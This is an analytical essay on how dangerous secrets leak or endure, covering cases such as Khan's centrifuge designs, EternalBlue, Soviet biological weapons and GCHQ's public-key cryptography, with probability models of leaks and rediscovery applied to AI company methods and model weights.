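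The Soviet Union tested its first bomb based on radiation compression in November 1955, three years after the first American test of the Teller-Ulam design. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet scientists got the idea from the American test. The explosion scattered unusual heavy atoms around the world, and a skilled laboratory could have inferred from them that the fuel had been under enormous compression. The American science adviser Vannevar Bush wanted to postpone the test, partly because he expected it to help the Soviet programme. Bethe thought Soviet scientists probably had learned from the debris, but admitted he could not prove it.

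The timing fits this theory, but Soviet records do not support it very well. An internal report from 1955 says that work on the compression principle began in 1950, two years before the American test. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), a history from Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that espionage helped the early Soviet work but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. The laboratory has an interest in claiming credit, though its account is consistent with how long the scientists took to use Fuchs's 1948 report.

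The evidence that debris revealed the secret is stronger for Britain. The Americans gave British scientists samples from the 1955 Soviet test, and Bethe said the British told him in 1960 that the samples had led them to the idea of compression. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957.

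## Which other weapons secrets leaked, and which were kept?

The Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets may not be typical. The Manhattan Project had about half a million employees, and some of its scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. Other secrets were known to fewer people or sought by less determined rivals. Of the six cases below, centrifuge designs and two sets of hacking tools leaked, while German nerve agents, the Soviet biological weapons programme and a British discovery in cryptography stayed secret for years.

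| Secret | Who held it | How it got out | How long that took | How long before the recipient could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's centrifuge designs | A European company and its contractors | A contractor's employee copied them | About 4 years | 28 months for Pakistan and about 15 years for Iran; Libya never did |
| EternalBlue | The NSA | An unidentified group published it | Over 5 years | 28 days |
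| Trenchant's exploits | An American defence contractor | A manager sold them | Not public | Not public |
| German nerve agents | A chemical company and the German army | Allied troops captured shells | Over 8 years | Almost at once as captured shells, but years for new production |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | The Soviet government | A senior scientist defected | About 16 years | Months, as grounds for diplomatic pressure |
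| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, a British intelligence agency | Outsiders rediscovered it | 2 to 6 years | At once |

### How centrifuge designs spread from the Netherlands to Libya

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, which leaves a higher share of uranium-235 in the middle. A plant links many centrifuges into a cascade, and each stage enriches the gas a little more. Ord notes that centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as other ways of separating uranium. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they also use far less electricity than the main alternatives and are easier to hide, so they suit a secret weapons programme.

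Centrifuge technology had already leaked from the Soviet Union. Gernot Zippe helped develop the modern centrifuge in a Soviet laboratory as a captured scientist after the Second World War. He left in 1956 and continued the work in Germany and the United States. By the early 1970s Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations, was developing more advanced versions.

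Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to Urenco's designs through his job at a Dutch subcontractor. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting the job in May 1972. He had no official clearance for the plant, but his employers let him go there many times. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year, staff at the plant asked him to translate two German centrifuge designs into Dutch and left him alone with them for 16 days.

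Dutch intelligence had begun watching Khan soon after he started, because he asked technical questions outside his own work. His employer moved him away from enrichment in October 1975, nearly a year after he saw the designs. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer considers the knowledge of suppliers even more important than the technology. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

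Khan later sold the technology to other countries. In a Dubai hotel room in 1987, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs, openDemocracy reports, but Iran struggled to build centrifuges from them and later bought machines and parts. It did not start installing centrifuge cascades at its Natanz plant until about 2002. The CIA had learned of the 1987 sale by 1989, but its analysts thought it was a one-off or had produced no results, according to The New World.

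Libya received even more help and achieved less. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the international nuclear inspectorate, describes how Khan offered Libya the technology in 1984 and Libya declined because it lacked the necessary people and industry. Libya bought some designs and components around 1990, but a UN embargo interrupted the deal. In 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya took until October 2000 to test one successfully. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, which Laufer calculates would have needed about a million parts. It had received none of the rotating parts when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Libya had also obtained documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had used them, and concluded that it lacked the ability to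 make the weapon's components.

Much less is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. He visited at least 13 times and may have traded centrifuge technology for missiles. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large hall of centrifuges, but it is unclear how much Khan contributed to the plant.

The usefulness of a leaked design depended on the recipient's people and industry. Pakistan enriched uranium in 28 months, while Libya, using related designs, never enriched any. Pakistan had Khan himself as well as his blueprints, and a government determined to match India. Libya reportedly paid the network over $100 million but had few engineers who could use what it bought.

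The Dutch could not undo the leak by improving their security. Khan's network held much of its sensitive information, including some about weapon design, in electronic form, and the IAEA warned that this made it easier to spread. Other countries did not learn enough from the Dutch experience. Nuclear Engineering International reports that at least two experts from MAN, a German firm that worked with Urenco, later gave Iraq centrifuge blueprints and advice.

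### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit, code that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. It targeted Microsoft Windows and belonged to the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency. In the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a 2017 Washington Post report, former employees say that some officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. But EternalBlue produced so much intelligence that one former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". The NSA used it for more than five years.

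In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft about one of its exploits, EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. It was unclear how they had obtained it, though former officials said the group's tools were identical to ones that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, was accused of taking.

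The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 28 days after publication. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea, had combined EternalBlue with code that spread it from computer to computer. The resulting program encrypted people's files, and the attackers demanded a ransom to unlock them. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that the attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. It might have done more damage if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" on the evening of 12 May.

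WannaCry could spread this quickly because the Shadow Brokers had published a working exploit that even a novice could use. If they had only described the flaw, attackers would have needed the skill to write an exploit themselves. By the time of the attack, more than 400,000 computers were already infected with another of the leaked tools, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

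Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because the military would notice a missing missile and the thief could fire it only once. The NSA still had its copy of EternalBlue after the theft, and anyone who downloaded another could use it repeatedly until the victims patched their computers, which many had not done. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, although the health service's digital agency had sent out warnings in March and April.

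### The manager who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, develops exploits for the United States and its allies. Peter Williams, its Australian general manager, stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

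The thefts lasted from April 2022 to August 2025, according to Information Age. Williams called himself "John Taylor" and signed contracts that promised him an initial payment for the components and further payments for support. The broker was Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. Williams also reportedly blamed a Trenchant developer for leaking exploits and fired him, SecurityWeek says. Few ordinary employees could have diverted suspicion that way.

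Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. A thief may sell a secret for much less than it is worth, because the thief did not pay to develop it. Prosecutors said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the court announcements do not name anyone Russia attacked with them.

### German nerve agents

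Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the nerve agent tabun in December 1936 while looking for new insecticides. German firms had to report inventions that might have military uses, so the army soon learned of it and made the research secret. A couple of years later, chemists working with Schrader found sarin, which is more poisonous. During the war Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, mostly at a large factory in Silesia.

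The Allies had nothing comparable and did not know that Germany did. In May 1943, British forces in Tunisia captured a German chemist who described the new agent to his interrogators. British intelligence wrote a report, but chemical weapons specialists discounted it. Britain and the United States took the threat seriously only in April 1945, when their troops found shells filled with an unfamiliar poison and chemists examined it.

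German leaders believed the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist, reportedly told Hitler so in 1943. He reasoned that research on related compounds had been published decades earlier and could have led foreign scientists to the same result. The Germans also noticed that American journals had stopped discussing some of this chemistry, probably because the United States was keeping its wartime research on insecticides such as DDT secret.

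Soviet physicists had made a similar inference from the silence about nuclear fission, and they were right. But the German mistake shows that such silence is weak evidence of a weapon, since a government may also stop publication to protect an insecticide that keeps its soldiers from catching typhus.

This mistake may have saved many lives, since Germany never used nerve agents in battle. How much it contributed is uncertain, because Hitler also had to fear retaliation with the Allies' large stocks of older gases, and by that stage of the war Allied bombers could reach German cities much more easily than German bombers could reach British ones. But if German leaders had known that only they had nerve agents, they would have had one less reason to hold back.

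### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The treaty came into force in 1975. At about the same time, the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, although many knew only a small part of it.

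Foreign governments had warning signs. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some independent scientists found the official explanation plausible, and outsiders could not examine the site properly.

The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain during a visit to Paris in October 1989. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, so he could explain how apparently civilian laboratories served the military. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership privately the following year, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

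The programme was easier to hide because its research also had civilian uses. A fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a satellite photograph cannot show which. The state also controlled its scientists' travel and their contact with foreigners, so an employee who wanted to reveal the programme had few chances. Pasechnik defected during one of the rare trips the authorities allowed him.

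For a long time, the Soviet Union hid mainly the existence and size of its programme, which is different from keeping the methods secret. Pasechnik's defection revealed the programme to governments without giving a terrorist group a usable weapon. It is harder to establish whether any of the programme's scientists sold their knowledge after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

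Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, and anyone who intercepted the key could read the messages. Public-key cryptography removes this problem by using two related keys. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps the other private to decrypt those messages.

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. If each prime has hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The public key contains the product,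 and only the owner knows the primes. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, discovered a different way for two people to agree on a key.

GCHQ kept this secret and made little use of it. In 1976 two researchers in California, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, independently published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same system as Cocks had. It became known as RSA, after their initials, and later helped protect purchases and other private communication on the internet.

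GCHQ did not reveal its own discoveries until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Its employees had kept quiet for 27 years about who thought of the idea first, though the idea was in textbooks for most of that time. Good security could protect GCHQ's papers, but it could not stop mathematicians elsewhere from working on the same problem.

### Why did some secrets last longer?

The number of people who knew a secret explains less than one might expect about whether it leaked. Suppose 30,000 people know a secret and each acts independently. For the secret to have an even chance of lasting 16 years, each person's chance of revealing it in a given year must be only about one in 700,000. For a group of 30, that chance could be about one in 700. The Soviet programme probably didn't require odds as low as the larger group's, because many employees did not know its purpose. But far more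 people still knew its secret than knew Trenchant's exploits, which leaked through one manager.

Whether a secret leaks depends on how easily the people who know it can pass it on, as well as on how many of them there are. Khan could fly home with his papers, and Williams could send files to Russia over encrypted channels. A Soviet biologist who tried to contact a foreign government risked prison or worse. AI researchers have freedoms much closer to Khan's and Williams's, so the Soviet record gives little reason to think a company can keep secrets by relying on its employees' discretion.

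An exploit or a blueprint can spread further after it leaks than a physical weapon can, because it is easy to copy and can be in many places at once. But a secret that is easy to copy does not always leak quickly. Cocks's method would have fitted on a few pages, and nobody is known to have taken it out of GCHQ.

The time between a leak and its use depends largely on the materials and industry required. To use EternalBlue, WannaCry's attackers needed computers and some code of their own. To enrich uranium with Khan's blueprints, a country needed special metals, precision machinery and people who could make thousands of centrifuges run together. Stolen model weights are more like EternalBlue, provided the thief already has enough chips, while stolen training methods are closer to Khan's blueprints because the thief still has to build something with them.

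Rivals' interest seems to be the most important difference between the secrets that leaked and those that were kept. Pakistan was looking for a way to enrich uranium when Khan offered his services, and a Russian broker was openly buying exploits when Williams approached it. By contrast, British specialists discounted their one good report about nerve agents. No spy is known to have taken GCHQ's discovery, but academics working on the same problem eventually solved it. Secrets about self-improving AI would attract both kinds of interest, since states want the systems and many competing researchers are trying to build them.

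### Which secrets are missing from this comparison?

All six cases are well known because the secret eventually came out or its holder revealed it. The list therefore leaves out secrets that governments still keep and leaks that nobody has noticed. The six cases show how secrets can leak or last, but not how often each happens.

Missing leaks make secrecy look more effective than it is, while missing kept secrets make it look less effective. For example, if 20 of 100 government secrets have leaked, and the public knows about ten of those leaks and five of the 80 secrets that were kept, two-thirds of the known cases are leaks, although the true share is a fifth. If 60 have leaked instead, and the public knows about five of those leaks and ten of the 40 kept secrets, a third of the known cases are leaks, although the true share is three-fifths.

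A leak can go undetected for years. A spying group was using tools linked to the NSA by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything, but the security company Symantec only discovered this three years later. Symantec's *Buckeye*, named after the group, suggests that the spies may have reconstructed the tools from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA leaked the tools by using them, and no theft was needed. CERT-EU (2019), which handles computer security for EU institutions, describes the group as Chinese.

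In an even earlier case, another Chinese group copied a different NSA-linked exploit in 2014, but the connection wasn't publicly known until Check Point Research reported it in 2021. The WannaCry attackers, by contrast, wanted a ransom, so they displayed their demand on victims' screens. Spies try to avoid being noticed, so the public record probably overrepresents leaks that led to conspicuous attacks.

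Investigators can also miss part of a leak they already know about. Libya first said it had turned to Khan's network in 1995. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that members of the network later gave the IAEA a different account, and Libya then admitted to contacts about a decade before that date. By then, inspectors had been in the country for years, with unusually good cooperation from its government.

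These gaps also make it hard to say how long a secret normally lasts. Ord uses the history of the atomic bomb to estimate that key ideas about AI would leak roughly two months to two years after a breakthrough, even with Los Alamos-level security. He acknowledges that Soviet spies may have benefited from unusual circumstances. Estimates based on known leaks may also be too short because they leave out secrets that are still safe. German nerve agents stayed secret for four times as long as his upper figure. But a secret can also leak well before the leak becomes known. The NSA's tools became public in April 2017, when at least one foreign group had already been using some of them for a year.

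## Why do dangerous discoveries get out, and how long does a secret last?

A dangerous discovery can get out if one of the many people who know about it talks, a rival sends spies, outsiders notice clues, somebody else finds it, or one holder decides to publish it. For example, the NSA's hacking tools leaked, and outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's cryptography. These causes work at different speeds, and a measure that slows one may do nothing about the others.

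### Many people who know

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody leaks it for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). If p is 0.001, a group of 50 has about a 78% chance of keeping the secret for five years. For a group of 5,000 the chance is practically zero, because about five of them would leak it in an average year.

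The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate it to find out whether huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He used three American scandals: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. For each, he used the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure to calculate the value of p that would have made exposure by then as likely as not.

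The rate was about four leaks a year per million people for both PRISM (30,000 people, six years) and Tuskegee (6,700 people, 25 years). For the FBI case (500 people, six years), it was 245, about 60 times as high. The table shows the results of the formula above for the lowest and highest of these rates, and for the example rate of one in a thousand.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 50 people keep it for five years | 500 people | 5,000 people |
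|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (PRISM) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 94% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a thousand | 78% | 8% | Practically zero |

If 500 people at an AI company know an important training method, the company is almost certain to keep it secret for five years at the lowest leak rate, but has little better than even odds at the FBI rate. The data therefore don't settle whether a group of that size can keep a secret that long.

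Grimes's own formula for the chance of exposure, 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), is slightly different. It gives nearly the same answers for small groups but understates the chance for large ones. This is because it uses the probability of at least one leak in a year, which is capped at 1, instead of the average number of leaks per year, which can be higher. For 411,000 NASA employees hiding a fake moon landing, Grimes gets a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. The simpler formula gives 1.8 years, so correcting the mistake strengthens the case against the conspiracy theory.

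His paper also contained a more obvious error. When he allowed for members of the group dying, his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling after a few decades, which is impossible because a secret that has been exposed stays exposed. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, traces this to a basic calculus mistake. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations and noted that his main results did not change because they assumed a group of constant size.

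Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his algebra. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that all three cases came to light, which makes people look less discreet than they are. The headcounts make people look more discreet, because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, each was 100 times as likely to leak as he calculated. Grimes acknowledges both problems and expects the true rate to be higher than his lowest estimate.

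Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, who revealed PRISM, was a contractor who discovered what the agency was doing. A company that counts only the researchers it has officially told about a method may therefore be using too small an N. It should also count the system administrators who could open the files.

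The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, but the study became a scandal only in 1972, when Peter Buxtun, a health official, took it to the press. Information can be public for years before the right person understands it. Soviet physicists, for example, overlooked an American article that pointed towards plutonium.

### Why people don't leak independently

Both formulas assume that one person's decision to leak doesn't affect anyone else's. In a later version of the model, presented in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) also states the assumption that the process is "memoryless", meaning that a secret that has lasted ten years is exactly as likely to leak next year as a new one.

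Neither assumption is realistic for people who work together. If a company breaks a promise about safety, hundreds of employees may become more willing to talk in the same week. If one of them talks and goes unpunished, others may follow. A break-in can also expose what every employee knows, however discreet they are.

Organisations also differ in how likely their members are to leak, which makes it less surprising when a large group keeps a secret for a long time. Suppose that in half of all organisations nobody ever leaks, and that in the other half p is 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but a group of 5,000 has about a 50% chance of keeping a secret for five years, because it may be in the half that never leaks. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which severely punished employees who talked, may have been close to never leaking.

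Some people are also much more likely to leak than others. One person with an even chance of leaking in a given year adds as much risk as 693 people with a chance of one in a thousand. Cutting the number of people who know a secret from 1,000 to 500 achieves little if the most likely leaker remains. Klaus Fuchs would probably have survived such a cut at Los Alamos because his work on the bomb's theory was so valuable.

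### Deliberate espionage

A rival who wants the secret can look for the employees most likely to leak it. Suppose an intelligence service approaches 40 of a company's 2,000 employees each year, and only one in 100 of those approached agrees to help. The chance that it recruits at least one of them within five years is about 87%, and careless leaks by other employees would add to the risk. Some people also leak without being recruited, as Theodore Hall and Fuchs did when they volunteered to help Soviet intelligence.

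Grimes's rates leave out almost all leaks of this kind, because his three secrets all reached the newspapers. If a state wanted an AI company's methods, a leak would be more likely than any of the three scandals suggests, but nobody has good data on how much more likely.

A spy who stays in place can also deliver new secrets as the company discovers them. The rival is then never further behind than the time between the spy's reports, even though each method is secret when it is new.

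### Clues from silence and success

Outsiders can sometimes learn a secret without anyone telling them. The lack of articles on fission led Flyorov to infer that the Americans were interested in a bomb. German chemists made a similar inference about nerve agents, but they were wrong.

Trying to silence someone can reveal that they know something important. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, when only a few governments knew it. The US government sued in 1979 to stop publication, which revealed to everyone that the article contained something worth suppressing. It dropped the case that September after others had published similar material.

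Rivals learn more from a competitor's success than from its silence, because success shows that a search is worth making. Suppose a rival knows ten possible ways to improve a model, only one of which works, and needs a year to test each. Finding the right one takes five and a half years on average. If the rival can also tell from a competitor's product that the answer must be one of two, the average falls to a year and a half.

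In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had taught the model to do this with reinforcement learning, but it hid the full reasoning from users and kept the details of the training secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming, and published a paper explaining how it was trained. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for training, so DeepSeek may not have worked everything out independently. But OpenAI's customers, including its competitors, could see that the approach worked.

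### Rediscovery

Whether others will soon make the same discovery depends on what they already know. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. Ord notes that only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea in the next five years. In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

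His secret had lasted nearly six years because a necessary piece of knowledge was missing. Once that knowledge was public, the secret was out within a week. The same could happen to an AI company's method if the method depends on an idea that somebody is about to publish.

Three decades after the discovery of the chain reaction, the design of the bomb had become much easier to rediscover. Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable people could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. It gave the job to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and it allowed them to use only unclassified sources. When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the experiment in writing, and experts at the laboratory told them what would have happened.

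The physicists chose an implosion bomb, the harder of the two basic designs. After roughly three person-years of work, they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. This is strong evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design would not have stopped a competent country in the 1960s from designing a bomb. It is weaker evidence that such a country could have built a working weapon, because the physicists never had to obtain plutonium or build anything, and the experts' answers spared them real tests that might have failed for confusing reasons.

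There is better data on software flaws, because many people look for them and some keep records. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often a second person finds the same flaw. In one of them, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart compared about 200 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, with flaws that had become public. The zero-days came from a company that sells them to governments, according to Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. CyberScoop reports that Ablon and Bogart estimated a 5.7% chance each year that somebody else would find and disclose a given zero-day. At that rate, half of a secret collection would become public this way in about 12 years.

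Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections, and that comparing several private collections would have been better. The true rediscovery rate is probably higher than 5.7%, because the study misses cases where two governments find the same flaw and both keep it secret. The company that supplied the data also sells secret flaws, so it benefits from a low rate.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted cases in which different people reported the same flaw to the software's maker. According to Naked Security, they had records of more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption software OpenSSL, and first estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year. Their revised estimate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original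 disclosure.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a company that sells flaws probably prefers ones that others are unlikely to find, while public reports include many that are easy to find. The many rediscoveries in the first month suggest that researchers were using similar tools or looking in the same places. If so, a secret is most at risk when it is new, which an average yearly rate doesn't show.

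### Rediscovery with AI

Both studies were done when people did most of the searching, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could find a flaw he had already discovered in Linux's file-sharing software. He gave it the relevant section of the code 100 times. It found the flaw in eight runs, reported flaws that did not exist in 28, and missed the real one in the rest. When he gave it several times as much code, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs but also found a new one.

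Even an 8% success rate can threaten a secret, because anyone can run the model again. If the runs are independent, 50 of them have about a 98% chance of finding the flaw at least once. The user still has to tell the real flaw from the false alarms. Heelan had also already chosen the right code to examine, which is a large part of the work.

In July 2025, Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about until then. The attackers' secret lasted until somebody else's AI searched the same program. But Big Sleep had clues to start from, because Google's analysts had already seen signs that an attack was coming.

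In early 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. New Scientist later reported that the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. The AI therefore rediscovered only the last step, but this still suggests that publishing most of a dangerous discovery and withholding the final step may not keep it secret.

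These cases show that AI can rediscover secrets, but they don't provide a new yearly rate of rediscovery. They also give a reason to expect rediscoveries to cluster. If thousands of people have the same model, a flaw it can find may stay hidden until the model is released, and then many of them may find it at about the same time.

### One holder who decides to publish

Rediscovery also increases the number of people who can publish. After Fermi and Joliot-Curie had both thought of the chain reaction, Szilard asked them to keep quiet. He persuaded Fermi, with difficulty, but Joliot-Curie's team published two articles in *Nature* in March and April 1939. The second showed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April, one week after it appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission.

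Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people or groups, acting alone, can do something that affects everyone. Suppose 14 laboratories have found the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 5% chance of deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

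Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which well-meaning laboratories each estimate the value of publishing, with some random error. Publication is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a typical size of 1. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, and it is also the one most likely to be wrong. A single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that it should publish. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake is about 50% with four laboratories and about 97% with 20.

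The 14 laboratories would probably not judge independently, since their staff read the same papers and talk to one another. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would stay at 5%. The true figure is likely to lie between 5% and 51%. It could also change suddenly if a war or a competitor's announcement changed the minds of many AI researchers at once. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues.

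Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests, which they could do by discussing the decision as a group, deferring to others, or publishing only if the benefits look large. In one version of their model, a laboratory that shares the decision with three others should publish only if it estimates the value at 1 or more, instead of publishing whenever its estimate is above zero.

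The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history doesn't clearly support this advice, and says Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Snowden acted alone, and many people are glad he did. His case is a good reason not to apply the rule to every secret, but it is less persuasive for a method of building a weapon, because nobody can withdraw the method after publication if the optimist turns out to be wrong.

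### How long does a secret last?

Any one of these causes can end a secret, so how long it lasts depends on all of them together. Suppose an AI company's new method faces a yearly risk of 5% from talkative staff, 10% from spies, 20% from rediscovery and 5% from a decision to publish. If these are steady rates, they add up to 40% a year, and the method has an even chance of staying secret for about 1.7 years. Stopping all spying and leaks by staff would raise that only to about 2.8 years, because competitors could still rediscover the method and the company could still decide to publish it.

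These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why security lengthens the life of some secrets much more than others. It helps most with a particular model's weights, since nobody else will independently produce exactly the same ones, and least with a method that many laboratories are looking for.

The average lifetime can also mislead, because individual lifetimes vary widely. Ablon and Bogart's zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody reported them or an update happened to remove them. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or more. The researchers found no pattern that would predict which flaws would last. If flaws disappeared at a steady rate with the same average, a quarter would be gone within two years and a quarter would last more than nine and a half. The actual figures are quite close to this,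 so an old zero-day was not much more likely than a new one to survive another year. A government that counted on seven years could have lost its best tool within months.

Some secrets need to last only a short time. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that exposure doesn't mean a conspiracy has failed if the conspirators already got what they wanted. Similarly, a browser's maker needs to keep a security flaw secret only until users have installed the fix. Two months of secrecy could be enough for the browser flaw but useless for a method of making a biological weapon, which would stay dangerous for decades.

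### Is knowing the secret enough?

The main reason to doubt that leaks are so dangerous is that using the leaked information also takes tacit knowledge, which the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. In a 1995 article based partly on interviews with nuclear weapons designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing these weapons depends on such knowledge. The designers relied on judgement they had developed through years of calculations, tests and work with older colleagues, and they could not write all of it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the bomb. Later designers would have to reinvent much of the skill, even with the documents.

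The history of proliferation gives this some support. Countries that built a bomb after 1945 generally took longer than the Manhattan Project had, even though they knew a bomb would work. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet it decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and didn't test one until October 1952, more than five years later. But Britain also spent far less than the United States, so it's unclear how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

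In the Nth Country Experiment, the physicists at Livermore produced only a design for a weapon, and their training had prepared them more for calculations than for building one. The experiment therefore may not contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, although it appears to.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had plenty of money, members with scientific degrees and access to the published literature, but its biological weapons programme still failed. The anthrax bacteria it released in Tokyo in 1993 came from a harmless strain used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. The cult had more success with chemical weapons and made enough sarin to kill people in two attacks, though the factory it built to produce much larger amounts never worked as planned. Some of its problems came from poor management and its own secrecy rather than a lack of skill. So the need for tacit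 knowledge is a real obstacle, but how much protection it gives depends on the weapon and the group.

The need for skill gives much less protection when the dangerous discovery is software, because a program, unlike written instructions, already contains the skill of the person who wrote it. Other attackers could therefore reuse EternalBlue easily, and a thief can run a stolen model without understanding how the developer trained it.

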